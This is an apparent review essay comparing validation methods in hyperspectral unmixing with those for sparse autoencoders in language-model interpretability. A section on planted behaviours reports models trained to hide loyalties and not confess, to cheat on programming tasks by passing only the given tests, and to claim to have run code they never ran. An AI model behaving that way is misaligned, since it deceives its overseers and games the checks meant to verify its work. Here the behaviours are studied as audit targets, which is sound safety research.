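TopK again ranks first, but Matryoshka ranks last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka the best of the types they tested. Their main comparison did not include a plain TopK SAE. The two groups evidently used different set-ups. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features at a cosine of about 0.5 each, so an average over all true features could hardly exceed 0.5. TopK's score of 0.825 therefore implies either a wider dictionary or an average over latents.

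Training details may matter too. Matryoshka SAEs had many inactive latents at low L0, a problem Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced with an extra loss term. Both results could be correct for their own settings, but neither supports a general ranking of SAE types. Even on a shared benchmark, researchers need to fix the width, the L0 and the scoring rule before comparing architectures.

All four types recovered more at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although the true L0 is 34. This agrees with the earlier finding that setting L0 too low usually does more damage than setting it too high.

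### Comparing the difficulty of the two designs

A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough measure of difficulty. To work out which $k$ of $N$ known directions are active in one vector, the number of dimensions should be at least on the order of

$$k \ln(N/k)$$

The logarithm of the number of possible sets of active features grows at about this rate. For Korznikov and colleagues' design, which has 100 dimensions, the rule gives 20 × ln(160), or about 101. For SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, it gives 34 × ln(482), or about 210. The rule omits a constant that depends on the recovery method and the noise, so it can't show that 100 dimensions are too few or that 768 are enough. But it suggests that the first design is much closer to the limit.

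Other measures support the same conclusion. The cosines and interference values in the table assume random directions, except for the value of 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 32 | 21 |
| $k \ln(N/k)$ divided by dimensions | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Typical cosine with the most similar other feature | 0.36 | 0.15 |
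| Interference from other active features | 44% | 21% |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 (uneven version) | 1 in 2,000 |
| Correlation and hierarchy | none | both |
| Latents per true feature | 1 | 0.25 |

TopK's near-perfect result in the harder design is consistent with the rule because the two concern different tasks. The rule is about finding the active features in a single vector when the directions are already known. Training an SAE means finding the directions themselves, and errors on individual vectors can average out over many samples. TopK could therefore learn almost every direction while still often misjudging which features were active.

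One ordinary SAE learned the directions from the data with equal probabilities, so the data contained enough information to learn them. The other three therefore failed because of their architecture or training, and with a better training method they might succeed.

A real language model's place on this scale depends on how many features it has and how many are active at a time, and nobody knows either number. If a layer of Gemma-2-2B had 16,384 features with 40 active at a time, the count would be about 241, far below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. With a billion features and 200 active, the count would be about 3,080, which is more than the number of dimensions.

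### Interpreting a failure or a pass

Both SAE studies test on data generated from the equation the SAE assumes, which is the same-model trap by the standards of unmixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limitation and treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't.

That argument works only if the synthetic data are also easier than real activations in every other respect. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since their features are independent. Correlations would make it harder, but real activations also have more dimensions, which could make it easier. With 40 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 13 percent, compared with 44 percent in their data. An SAE that fails on their data might therefore still do well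 in Gemma, at least on features that are not closely related. The failures on SynthSAEBench are harder to dismiss because supervised classifiers succeeded on the same data.

High explained variance does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the features. On synthetic data, three SAE types explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost no features. The realism of the data hardly matters here, because a guarantee would also have to hold in simple artificial cases. The unmixing experiments led to the same conclusion with different algorithms and a handful of endmembers.

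A pass is weaker evidence because it shows only that a method can find the right answer if the data have the assumed form and the settings are right. TopK passed Korznikov and colleagues' first test almost perfectly, but on real activations it had no clear advantage over SAEs with partly random components. They concluded that its success was an artefact of the simplified design.

Passing would be stronger evidence if the generator broke the SAE's assumptions, as a ray-tracing program does for linear unmixing. Researchers have no physics of neural activations to simulate, but they can write down rival theories of how networks represent concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose generating data in which a concept occupies a curved surface instead of a single direction, and comparing how SAEs train on such data and on language models. Combining this with Halimi and colleagues' design would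 give a table with one row for each type of SAE and one column for each theory. The most useful entries would be those where an SAE is tested on data from a theory it wasn't built for, since a real network may well break the SAE's assumptions too.

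## Testing on real data whose composition is known

Generated data are artificial no matter how many assumptions the generator breaks, so remote sensing researchers also test their methods on real images. To score the results, they need the true composition of each pixel, which nobody has measured for the most popular images.

### Reference answers without measurements

A large share of unmixing papers use three scenes, Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban, with reference endmembers and abundances. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zhu, 2017) provides reference answers for 15 images, including these three, and explains how to make them. An analyst first decides which materials the image contains, using earlier papers and knowledge of the scene. For Samson and Jasper Ridge, the analyst then picks pixels that look pure and uses their spectra as the endmembers. Nobody can tell by eye whether a pixel is 30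 or 40 percent tree, so a least-squares program calculates the abundances from those endmembers under the usual constraints. The analyst compares the resulting abundance maps with published figures and checks that similar pixels have similar abundances. If something looks wrong, the analyst changes the settings and starts again.

A score against such a reference measures agreement with an analyst and a least-squares program. Another least-squares program with the same endmembers and constraints would get a perfect score regardless of what was actually on the ground, and a method that correctly handled light bouncing between trees and soil would score worse. The error of 0.149 that Dabier and colleagues reported on Urban has the same limitation.

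Urban also has three reference answers. Early papers used four endmembers: asphalt road, grass, tree and roof. Later papers used six, separating soil from asphalt and splitting roofs into two kinds, one of which shares its endmember with shadow. Zhu added a version with five. A pixel that is half asphalt and half soil would count as pure "asphalt road" in the first version and as an even mixture in the other two. Each version may suit some purpose, but an error reported on Urban means little unless the paper specifies which version it used.

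### Mixtures made in a laboratory

In *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation*, Zhao, Chen and He (2019) also reject the usual substitutes for ground truth, such as inspecting the maps, comparing reconstruction errors or treating another algorithm's output as correct. They made 36 mixtures and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera. They also photographed the pure ingredients, so they could test abundance estimates without first finding the endmembers.

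One set of mixtures consisted of printed magenta, yellow and cyan squares about 0.2 millimetres wide. Each camera pixel covered 0.86 millimetres, so it blended roughly 20 squares, much as a satellite pixel blends fields. Fully constrained least squares, which requires non-negative abundances that sum to one, had errors of 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points. It did worst on an even mixture of magenta and yellow, which it estimated as 60 percent magenta.

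The linear model did much worse on coloured quartz sand, where light passes from grain to grain before it reaches the camera. For a mixture of equal parts red, green, blue and white sand, it estimated only 2.5 percent white instead of 25 percent. Hapke's model of light in granular material, the source of the soil formula in the previous section, estimated 33 percent. K-Hype, which adds a flexible non-linear term to the linear model, estimated 22 percent. The experimenters had weighed the sands and supplied the correct endmembers, so the linear model's error came from its assumption about mixing. Klindt and colleagues' elephant and ball test is the nearest equivalent for activations, but it had no measured amounts to recover.

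In a third set, a plastic board stood beside the printed squares and reflected extra light onto them. Dropping the sum-to-one constraint reduced the error in four of five mixtures, in one case from 35.6 points to 7.1, whereas it had made little difference without the board. The constraint probably did harm here because reflected light adds to the direct light instead of replacing part of it.

A test can be unfair even when the composition is known. Zhao and colleagues also used five algorithms to find the endmembers in the printed mixtures, and the resulting spectra were 10 to 21 degrees from the true ones. But an algorithm needs samples of differing composition to locate the pure ingredients, as in the worked example with three samples, and each image contained a single mixture with nearly the same proportions in every pixel.

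Later laboratory datasets contain more variety. *A Multisensor Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset For Unmixing of Intimate Mixtures* (2023) describes 325 mixtures of up to five clay powders, recorded with 13 sensors. The researchers mixed the powders themselves, so they knew the proportions, and they used X-ray analysis to check that each sample was evenly mixed. *A Benchmark Linear Unmixing Dataset With Spectral Variability and Ground Truth* (2025) uses printed colours again, with four colours in known proportions. These printed sheets, recorded under a lamp, are still much simpler than a landscape seen through the atmosphere.

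### Checking abundances with a tape measure

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, created an outdoor scene of known composition by laying square patches of bitumen, red metal and red, blue and green fabric on grass at Oberpfaffenhofen. Each material came in five sizes, from 25 centimetres to 3 metres across. An aircraft then recorded the field with pixels 0.7 metres wide. HySime overestimated the number of components in this dataset, DLR HySU.

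Nobody knows exactly how much fabric lies in any one pixel, because that depends on where the pixel's edges fell. But the researchers know the area of each patch, and the abundances around it should add up to that area:

$$A_{\text{est}} = A_{\text{pix}} \sum_i a_{i,m}$$

Here $A_{\text{pix}}$ is the ground area of a pixel, 0.49 square metres, and $a_{i,m}$ is the estimated abundance of material $m$ in pixel $i$. Suppose a 25-centimetre patch falls across four pixels, with estimated abundances of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. They sum to 0.13, which gives an area of 0.0637 square metres. The true area is 0.0625, so the error is 2 percent.

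If all four estimates were 0.01 too high, the area would be off by another 31 percent of the true value. The same error in each of 30 pixels around a 3-metre patch would add only 1.6 percent, so small patches make the test far more sensitive. However, errors in neighbouring pixels can cancel, so a correct area doesn't prove that each pixel's estimate is right.

The first tests, in 2021, gave errors of around 2 percent for the largest patches and 20 percent for the smallest. Fully constrained least squares was generally the most accurate method, but it failed on the smallest patch of green fabric, whose spectrum resembles that of the surrounding grass.

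Cerra, Pato and Carmona tested the methods with added noise in *Abundance Estimation Methods in Spectral Unmixing for Real Data* (2026). All methods made large errors at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 decibels or below, where the noise is at least about a third as strong as the signal. From 25 decibels upwards, the methods performed about equally well. Noise affected the estimates for bitumen most because its spectrum is flat. Cerra and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may use a featureless endmember like this to adjust the overall brightness of a noisy pixel.

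They also enlarged the library from 6 spectra to 18. The 12 new ones, such as asphalt, trees and stressed grass, came from the surrounding area and were unrelated to the patches. Another test limited how many spectra could contribute to a pixel, trying every combination of the allowed size and keeping the one with the smallest residual. The table shows average area errors in percent, without added noise.

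| Method | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | 50 cm | 25 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 spectra, non-negative only | 3.38 | 3.08 | 10.63 | 21.26 | 25.24 | 12.72 |
| 18 spectra, sum to one, no limit | 3.92 | 6.68 | 13.65 | 17.59 | 59.41 | 20.25 |
| The same, at most 6 per pixel | 4.30 | 6.80 | 14.61 | 16.35 | 37.17 | 15.85 |
| The same, at most 2 per pixel | 4.96 | 6.84 | 14.25 | 28.77 | 100 | 31.03 |
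| The same, at most 1 per pixel | 4.98 | 11.29 | 40.99 | 98.04 | 100 | 51.06 |

The limit of six reduced the average error from 20.25 to 15.85 percent, but the whole gain came from the 25-centimetre patches. Over the other four sizes, the average error was about 10.5 percent with or without the limit. There are only five 25-centimetre patches, each covering about four pixels, so the evidence that a limit helps comes from roughly 20 pixels.

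With a stricter limit, the error for the smallest patches was 100 percent in every case, which means that the method found none of the material. A pixel with a 25-centimetre patch probably contains little besides that material and grass, so a limit of two should have been enough. But real grass varies, and the best-fitting pair may have been two grass-like spectra. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, setting L0 too low made latents blend features. On the field, the limit was apparently correct, but the method still lost the weakest component because the library didn't describe the background perfectly. The same could happen in an SAE whenever common features vary more than its latents allow, although this is an inference from the field results.

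The sum-to-one constraint generally improved results on this field, especially with noisy data and larger patches. It made results worse in highly mixed pixels, particularly when the library held 18 spectra. If the grass in a pixel is 5 percent darker than the grass in the library, a method without the constraint can let the abundances sum to 0.95. With the constraint, the method has to assign the missing 5 percent to other spectra, and a larger library contains more wrong candidates. An error of this size hardly matters for a 3-metre patch, but it can be larger than the abundance of a 25-centimetre patch, which may fill only 3 percent of a pixel.

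Eighteen spectra form 18,564 possible sets of six, so a computer can try them all. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has over 700 billion sets of three, so nobody could repeat this experiment exactly on an SAE. But a researcher could add irrelevant directions to a trained dictionary, recompute the codes and check whether the results worsen first for weak latents, as they did for the small patches.

### Compiled programs and board games

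Researchers can build networks whose internals they partly know, although they can't place a concept in a network the way they can place a piece of fabric on a lawn. The more they know about such a network, the less it usually resembles an ordinary language model.

Researchers know the most about compiled networks. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program into a transformer's weights without any training. Each variable in the program gets its own coordinates in the activations, so researchers know where each one is. But these separate coordinates also remove the superposition that makes SAEs necessary. Researchers have mostly used compiled networks to test methods for finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation, and less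 often to test dictionaries.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers also differ from trained networks because they contain only the parts their program needs and use hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them by degree. A more realistic benchmark of 86 programs trains a compressed network to respond to interventions as the uncompressed one does. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) goes further and trains an existing language model to reproduce a compiled algorithm's internal representations layer by layer.

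Some ordinarily trained networks resemble compiled ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a RASP program and use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient. They often recovered simple programs from small transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. These models were trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, so the result doesn't show that a model of English works the same way.

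Board games provide a less complete answer for networks that learned by themselves. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random games of Othello. It receives only a list of moves and predicts the next one. Replaying the moves shows which discs are on the board, so the true board state is known for every activation. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses OthelloGPT as a test case.

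In 2024, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reported many SAE latents that seemed to reflect the board, such as latents for a piece on a particular square or for a pin in chess. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) defines a score for such latents, called coverage. It treats latent $i$ as a detector that fires when

$$f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}$$

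where $f_i^{\max}$ is the latent's maximum value and $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For each property of the board, the score takes the highest F1 that any latent reaches, and then averages over all properties. Chess has 768 of them, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

Coverage assumes that the network uses the same properties as the scorer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found in 2023 that OthelloGPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas a person would probably describe the disc as black or white. OthelloGPT therefore represents a black disc differently depending on whose turn it is.

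An SAE with a perfect latent for "my disc on this square" could therefore get a poor score. Suppose black and white discs are equally common on the square and the players alternate. As a detector of black discs, the latent is right half the times it fires and detects half of all black discs, for an F1 of 0.5. A cruder latent that fires whenever the square is occupied has the same precision but detects every black disc, so its F1 is 0.67 and it would rank higher under the wrong reference. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes its 128 Othello properties in terms of black and white, so anyone reusing them should check which convention the scoring code follows.

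### Networks that learn a hidden process

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers to predict the symbols from such a process with four states and six symbols. Each network's predictions were close to the best possible. X then grouped each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the states and estimated how often one state follows another.

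The experiment had three levels of difficulty, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed the state. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the recovered transition probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match. The last column gives the result after shuffling the recovered states.

| Symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
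|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, recovery of the hidden states was good, but it was almost as good from a network with random weights. That network's activations still depend on the recent symbols, which reveal much of the state. Only the middle case gives clear evidence of learned structure. So when a method finds the true hidden states in a network, they may come from the input rather than from training.

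Adding an SAE did not improve recovery, but this is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the SAE had 128 latents and trained for only two passes over about 19,000 activations. Some difficulty is still to be expected, because the symbols usually don't determine which state the process is in. A network can at best track a probability for each state, such as 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the designer's four discrete states become four continuous quantities.

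These probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, as abundances do. If the network represents them linearly, its activations form a shape with the pure states at the corners, like the pixels of a hyperspectral scene. The sum-to-one constraint would then be correct for this part of the network, though it has no basis for activations in general. Sparsity would be a poor assumption because most of the probabilities are usually above zero. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests that such dense representations may help explain why some SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs.

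*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines both approaches. Its method trains an SAE, groups latents that lie in a common subspace, and fits a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions) to each group. The method passed a test on a transformer trained on data from a known hidden process. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, it then found 13 groups of latents that might represent such probabilities.

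The paper calls this evidence preliminary because of possible tiling artifacts, in which latents together span a triangle but a position inside it predicts nothing beyond what single latents already predict. In unmixing, an analyst could check a corner by visiting the place on the ground that it represents. In Gemma, nobody knows the hidden process, so success on the small transformer shows that the method can work but doesn't confirm any of the 13 groups.

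Networks can also learn a more compact representation than their designers expect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) derives an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed to track several interacting agents. For some processes, the trained transformers used fewer dimensions than this bound. A dictionary with one latent for each of the designer's variables would then have more parts than the network's representation.

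### Behaviours planted in language models

To test methods on full-sized language models, researchers train a model to behave in some unusual way and check whether an investigator can discover the behaviour. Models trained this way are called model organisms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run.

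With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. A tool that generated many text openings for the model to continue raised this to 58 percent. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, but they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected it in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 with an SAE, where latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. With other tools, the agent detected this model in up to 15 runs.

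In another case, the agent missed the behaviour even though the latents contained relevant evidence. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its active latents was for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. The success rate therefore depends on the investigator as well as the dictionary, whereas the area errors on the DLR field depend only on the unmixing.

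Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted more precise behaviours in the 720 small models of their benchmark, *Pando*. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions with a decision tree that uses one to four of ten input fields. For example, a model might answer yes only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Gradients measure how strongly each field influences the answer. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradients improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but SAEs did not reliably help.

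Both studies used SAEs that other researchers had trained on models without the planted behaviour. These SAEs may have lacked a latent for what the later training added, as a spectral library may lack a material, though in the regulation example, latents from the original model were good enough. A fairer test of dictionary learning would be to train a new SAE on each altered model, but this would take much more compute.

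The known answer also covers only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Zhong and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that their models store decision trees. A network could make the same decisions by adding up evidence, in which case a dictionary without a latent for each branch would be correct. Planted behaviours can show whether a dictionary helps predict what a model does, but they can't provide the true directions needed for a matched cosine score.

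### Does a planted behaviour resemble a natural one?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Models that had learned it during normal training, rather than in a separate step at the end, were often harder to interpret. Models trained on another quirky model's outputs were harder still. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

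Artificial training can make the test too easy. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models with implanted facts often revealed them when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because of quirks in the training documents. Artificial training can also make the test too hard by damaging the model, so that a tool looks worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that a sample of the Pando models scored 14 percent lower on conversation than the original model. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

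Researchers also need to check that the model shows the behaviour, because failing to detect a behaviour that it hardly shows would be weak evidence against the tool. For their tests in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their documented behaviour and kept seven.

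Kane and colleagues also used behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour produced 64 percent of the effect of full training for the false claims and none for the other two. This method doesn't use a dictionary, but the same behaviours could serve as tests for one. Using them avoids the artefacts of planting, although a prompt search can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

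For planted behaviours, Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by averaging the weights of the altered model and the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

The planted behaviour has its full strength at $q = 1$ and is gone at $q = 0$. Varying $q$ could give SAE researchers something like the DLR field's five patch sizes. They could make a series of models with decreasing $q$, train an SAE on each and record the value of $q$ at which the latents related to the behaviour disappear. They would have to measure the behaviour separately in each model, since it may not weaken in proportion to $q$.

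## Matching components against reference libraries

When the true composition of the data is unknown, an analyst can still compare a recovered component with entries in a reference library. A measured library holds separately recorded spectra of pure materials, and a match with one of these can identify the component. A derived library holds components from earlier factorisations, so a match shows only that two analyses gave similar answers.

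### Minerals at Cuprite

Cuprite, a mining district in Nevada, is the usual test case for measured libraries. AVIRIS, an airborne NASA camera, recorded it in 224 bands, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes laboratory spectra of minerals for comparison with the recorded data. *Theoretical and Practical Progress in Hyperspectral Pixel Unmixing with Large Spectral Libraries* (2024) uses 481 of these spectra. The review *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) shows that the standard score is the spectral angle between each recovered endmember and the USGS spectrum of the mineral it should represent.

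Suppose minerals A and B reflect the percentages of light shown below in four bands. An algorithm recovers mineral A at half its library brightness, as (30, 25, 20, 25). The angle to A is zero, because brightness doesn't affect the angle, and the angle to B is 4.0 degrees. Now suppose an imperfect correction for water vapour in the air left the second band 15 percent too dark.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Angle to the component |
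|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered component | 30 | 21.25 | 20 | 25 | |
| Library spectrum of A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 3.8° |
| Library spectrum of B | 60 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 2.6° |

The best match is now the wrong mineral, and its angle is about as small as EndNet's average on the Urban scene. The numbers are invented, but the size of the error is realistic. Borsoi and colleagues cite a water-quality study in which reflectance was off by up to 15 percent after atmospheric correction.

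The Cuprite references have known faults of this kind. *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches* (2015) mentions calibration differences between the image and the USGS library, and notes that the mineral maps used for comparison come from 1995 data while the image dates from 1997. *Hyperspectral Unmixing via Turbo Bilinear Approximate Message Passing* (2015) advises caution with any spectral angle on Cuprite, partly because nobody knows exactly which materials are there. An earlier study had conjectured that the area contains the mineral sphene, but none of the algorithms in the paper's comparison recovered anything close to it.

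### One material, many spectra

One material has many spectra, and would even if the instrument were perfect. This is called endmember variability. Many of the USGS spectra are variations of the same substance, according to *Spectral Unmixing Comparison with Sparse, Iterative and Mixed Integer Programming Models* (2025). Grain size and impurities alter some bands of a mineral's spectrum more than others. In the pyrite samples that Borsoi and colleagues plot, different parts of the spectrum vary independently.

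Lighting affects the spectral angle less. Borsoi and colleagues compared each of 30 red-roof pixels from the Pavia image with a rescaled copy of the pixels' average. The mean correlation was 0.993, so the pixels differed mostly in brightness, which the angle ignores. Deep shadow is an exception because light scattered from the sky is bluer than direct sunlight.

In *Unmixing urban hyperspectral imagery with a Gaussian mixture model on endmember variability*, Zhou, Wetherley and Gader (2018) avoided the mismatch between laboratory and airborne spectra by building their library from the images themselves. They marked areas of pure material around Santa Barbara and sorted the spectra into six classes, such as roof, soil and tree. This gave 3,287 spectra at a pixel size of 16 metres and 15,426 at 4 metres, 3,208 of them for trees.

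The smaller library allows about 14 quadrillion combinations of one spectrum per class. Methods that test combinations one by one therefore needed a reduced library of 61 spectra, which still allows about 470,000 combinations. Zhou and colleagues instead described each class by a probability distribution with several peaks, so a pixel's tree spectrum could lie anywhere in the region that tree spectra occupy. Their accuracy was comparable to that of the exhaustive search.

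When a library has several spectra for one mineral, the analyst also has to choose one as the reference. For its comparison on Cuprite, *MiSiSUn* chose the spectra whose abundance maps looked most like the geological map. This is sensible, but it uses the image to help select the references for judging results on that same image. Choosing the variant closest to the recovered endmember would be worse, because the angle between them would tend to shrink as variants were added to the library.

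Despite these problems, a measured library contains information that does not come from an unmixing algorithm. For example, someone identified a sample as alunite before recording its spectrum.

### OpenFluor

Chemists who study natural water rarely have that advantage, because they don't know which substances cause most of the fluorescence. They compare their PARAFAC components with each other's instead. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *OpenFluor*, introduced an online database for this purpose, which opened with over 200 components from more than 30 studies. Two components match if the product of their excitation and emission congruences is high enough:

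$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ex}} \times \theta_{\text{em}} \ge 0.95$$

If both spectra agree equally well, each needs a cosine of at least 0.975, or an angle of at most 13 degrees.

Before OpenFluor, researchers mostly treated components as the same if their peaks were in roughly the same positions. In 2012, Ishii and Boyer reviewed three humic-like components (humic substances come from decayed plants) that seemed to occur almost everywhere. They found many inconsistencies in how supposedly identical components behaved. They described one component as having an emission peak anywhere between about 434 and 520 nanometres. Murphy and colleagues found dozens of spectra in OpenFluor that fitted this description but matched each other poorly. Some of the inconsistencies may therefore have arisen because different substances were given the same name.

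The label "tryptophan-like" had a similar problem, because studies had applied it to at least three different components. In one study, one of these correlated strongly with lignin, which is found in wood. Another appeared in Baltic and Antarctic sea ice, the North Atlantic and the Florida Everglades, with the same fine structure in its emission spectrum each time. Such detailed agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that a single compound may cause it.

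A threshold of 0.95 can still be too lenient. If an emission spectrum is a bell-shaped peak 82 nanometres wide at half its height, a copy shifted by 15 nanometres has a congruence of 0.955 with the original. Wünsch, Bro and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging patterns in the global distribution of dissolved organic matter fluorescence*, show that salicylic acid and ferulic acid, two different compounds, pass as interchangeable by their emission spectra. They propose a stricter measure:

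$$\text{SSC} = \text{TCC} - (\alpha + \beta)$$

SSC stands for shift- and shape-sensitive congruence. TCC is Tucker's congruence, $\alpha$ is a penalty for a difference in peak position, and $\beta$ is a penalty for a difference in peak area.

Wünsch and colleagues compared 478 components from 90 published models, using this measure for emission and ordinary congruence for excitation. The average component matched 3.8 others, but 111 components matched none. Only 24 of the models were highly similar as a whole to at least one other model. The matches formed six clusters, and components in the same cluster often came from very different environments.

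One explanation is that similar chemical reactions take place in water everywhere. But model similarity tended to follow the number of components the researchers had extracted, especially those that emit visible light, rather than the chemistry or biology of the sampling sites. About half the models had at most two components with emission peaks above 420 nanometres, although other research suggests that at least three are needed in the visible range. A model with too few components blends several substances into one component, and Wünsch and colleagues suspect that one of the six clusters, with emission peaks near 480 nanometres, consists partly of such blends.

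A derived library can therefore contain the same mistake many times. If dozens of studies choose too few components, they may all report the same blend, and a new study that also chooses too few will find many matches. Hedging in a narrow SAE is the same kind of error and could recur across dictionaries in the same way.

A component can match a pure compound without being that compound. Murphy and colleagues found that a component from the Mackenzie River in northern Canada closely resembled sodium salicylate, a common pharmaceutical. To rule out the drug, they needed to know that the watershed is mostly forest and wetland with few people. They attributed the signal to similar compounds from trees.

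### Directions from labelled data

No one has measured a feature in isolation, so interpretability has no equivalent of the USGS library. The closest substitute is a direction computed from labelled inputs. A researcher averages the activations for inputs that contain a concept and subtracts the average over all inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used such directions as an early reference for SAEs.

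To see what such a direction contains, suppose that an activation is a sum of features $f_j$, each with strength 1 when present. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[x] = \big(1 - P(A)\big) f_A + \sum_{j \neq A} \big(P(j \mid A) - P(j)\big) f_j$$

Features that are independent of concept $A$ drop out of the sum, but those that tend to occur with it remain. If $A$ and $B$ each occur in 10 percent of inputs, and half the inputs with $A$ also contain $B$, the result is $0.9 f_A + 0.4 f_B$. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are perpendicular and have equal length, this direction is 24 degrees from $f_A$.

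Makelov and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing an artificial task. Each prompt introduced two people, repeated one of the names and stopped where the other name should follow, like "Anna and Tom came home, and Tom handed the key to". The names and their order varied independently. The researchers edited GPT-2's activations by swapping one labelled direction for another. In more than 80 percent of cases, the model then made the same prediction as when they replaced the whole activation. SAEs trained on the same activations gave less control, even when the edits changed several latents.

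On ordinary text, regression can separate $A$ from $B$ if $B$ has labels too, but it can't remove the influence of unlabelled concepts. Purifying a mineral, by contrast, can remove contaminants the chemist doesn't know about. Labelled directions therefore aren't pure in the way a laboratory sample is, although they are independent of the SAE because no SAE was used to make them.

Supervised probes, which are classifiers trained to read a labelled concept from activations, have the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with attributes that people had annotated in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. Since one attribute may be split among several latents, they also combined up to three latents and counted the attribute as detected if any of them fired.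 This worked better than using the single best latent, but all four types of SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings of the bird photographs. Larger dictionaries get more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an even larger gap between a probe and single latents. The probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation criteria for that quantity.

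A gap like this doesn't prove that the SAE missed a feature, because a probe can add up several features, just as a library spectrum of granite would combine quartz, feldspar and mica. A probe can also pick up information that the network stores but never uses. *SPARC* (2025), which looks for the best latent for each of 432 labelled image concepts, acknowledges that its test assumes labelled attributes correspond to isolated latent directions. A match between a latent and a probe is good evidence about what the latent detects, but a missing match may only mean that the label doesn't correspond to one of the network's own units, as with black and white discs in OthelloGPT.

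### Latents from other dictionaries

Latents from other trained SAEs could also serve as a library. If two SAEs were trained on the same layer, researchers can compare their decoder directions. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) requires matched latents to be each other's nearest neighbours and uses a cosine of 0.7 (about 46 degrees) as its main threshold. OpenFluor would reject a match between spectra with a cosine that low. But a cosine of 0.7 between latents is very unlikely to arise by chance, because among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given latent would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

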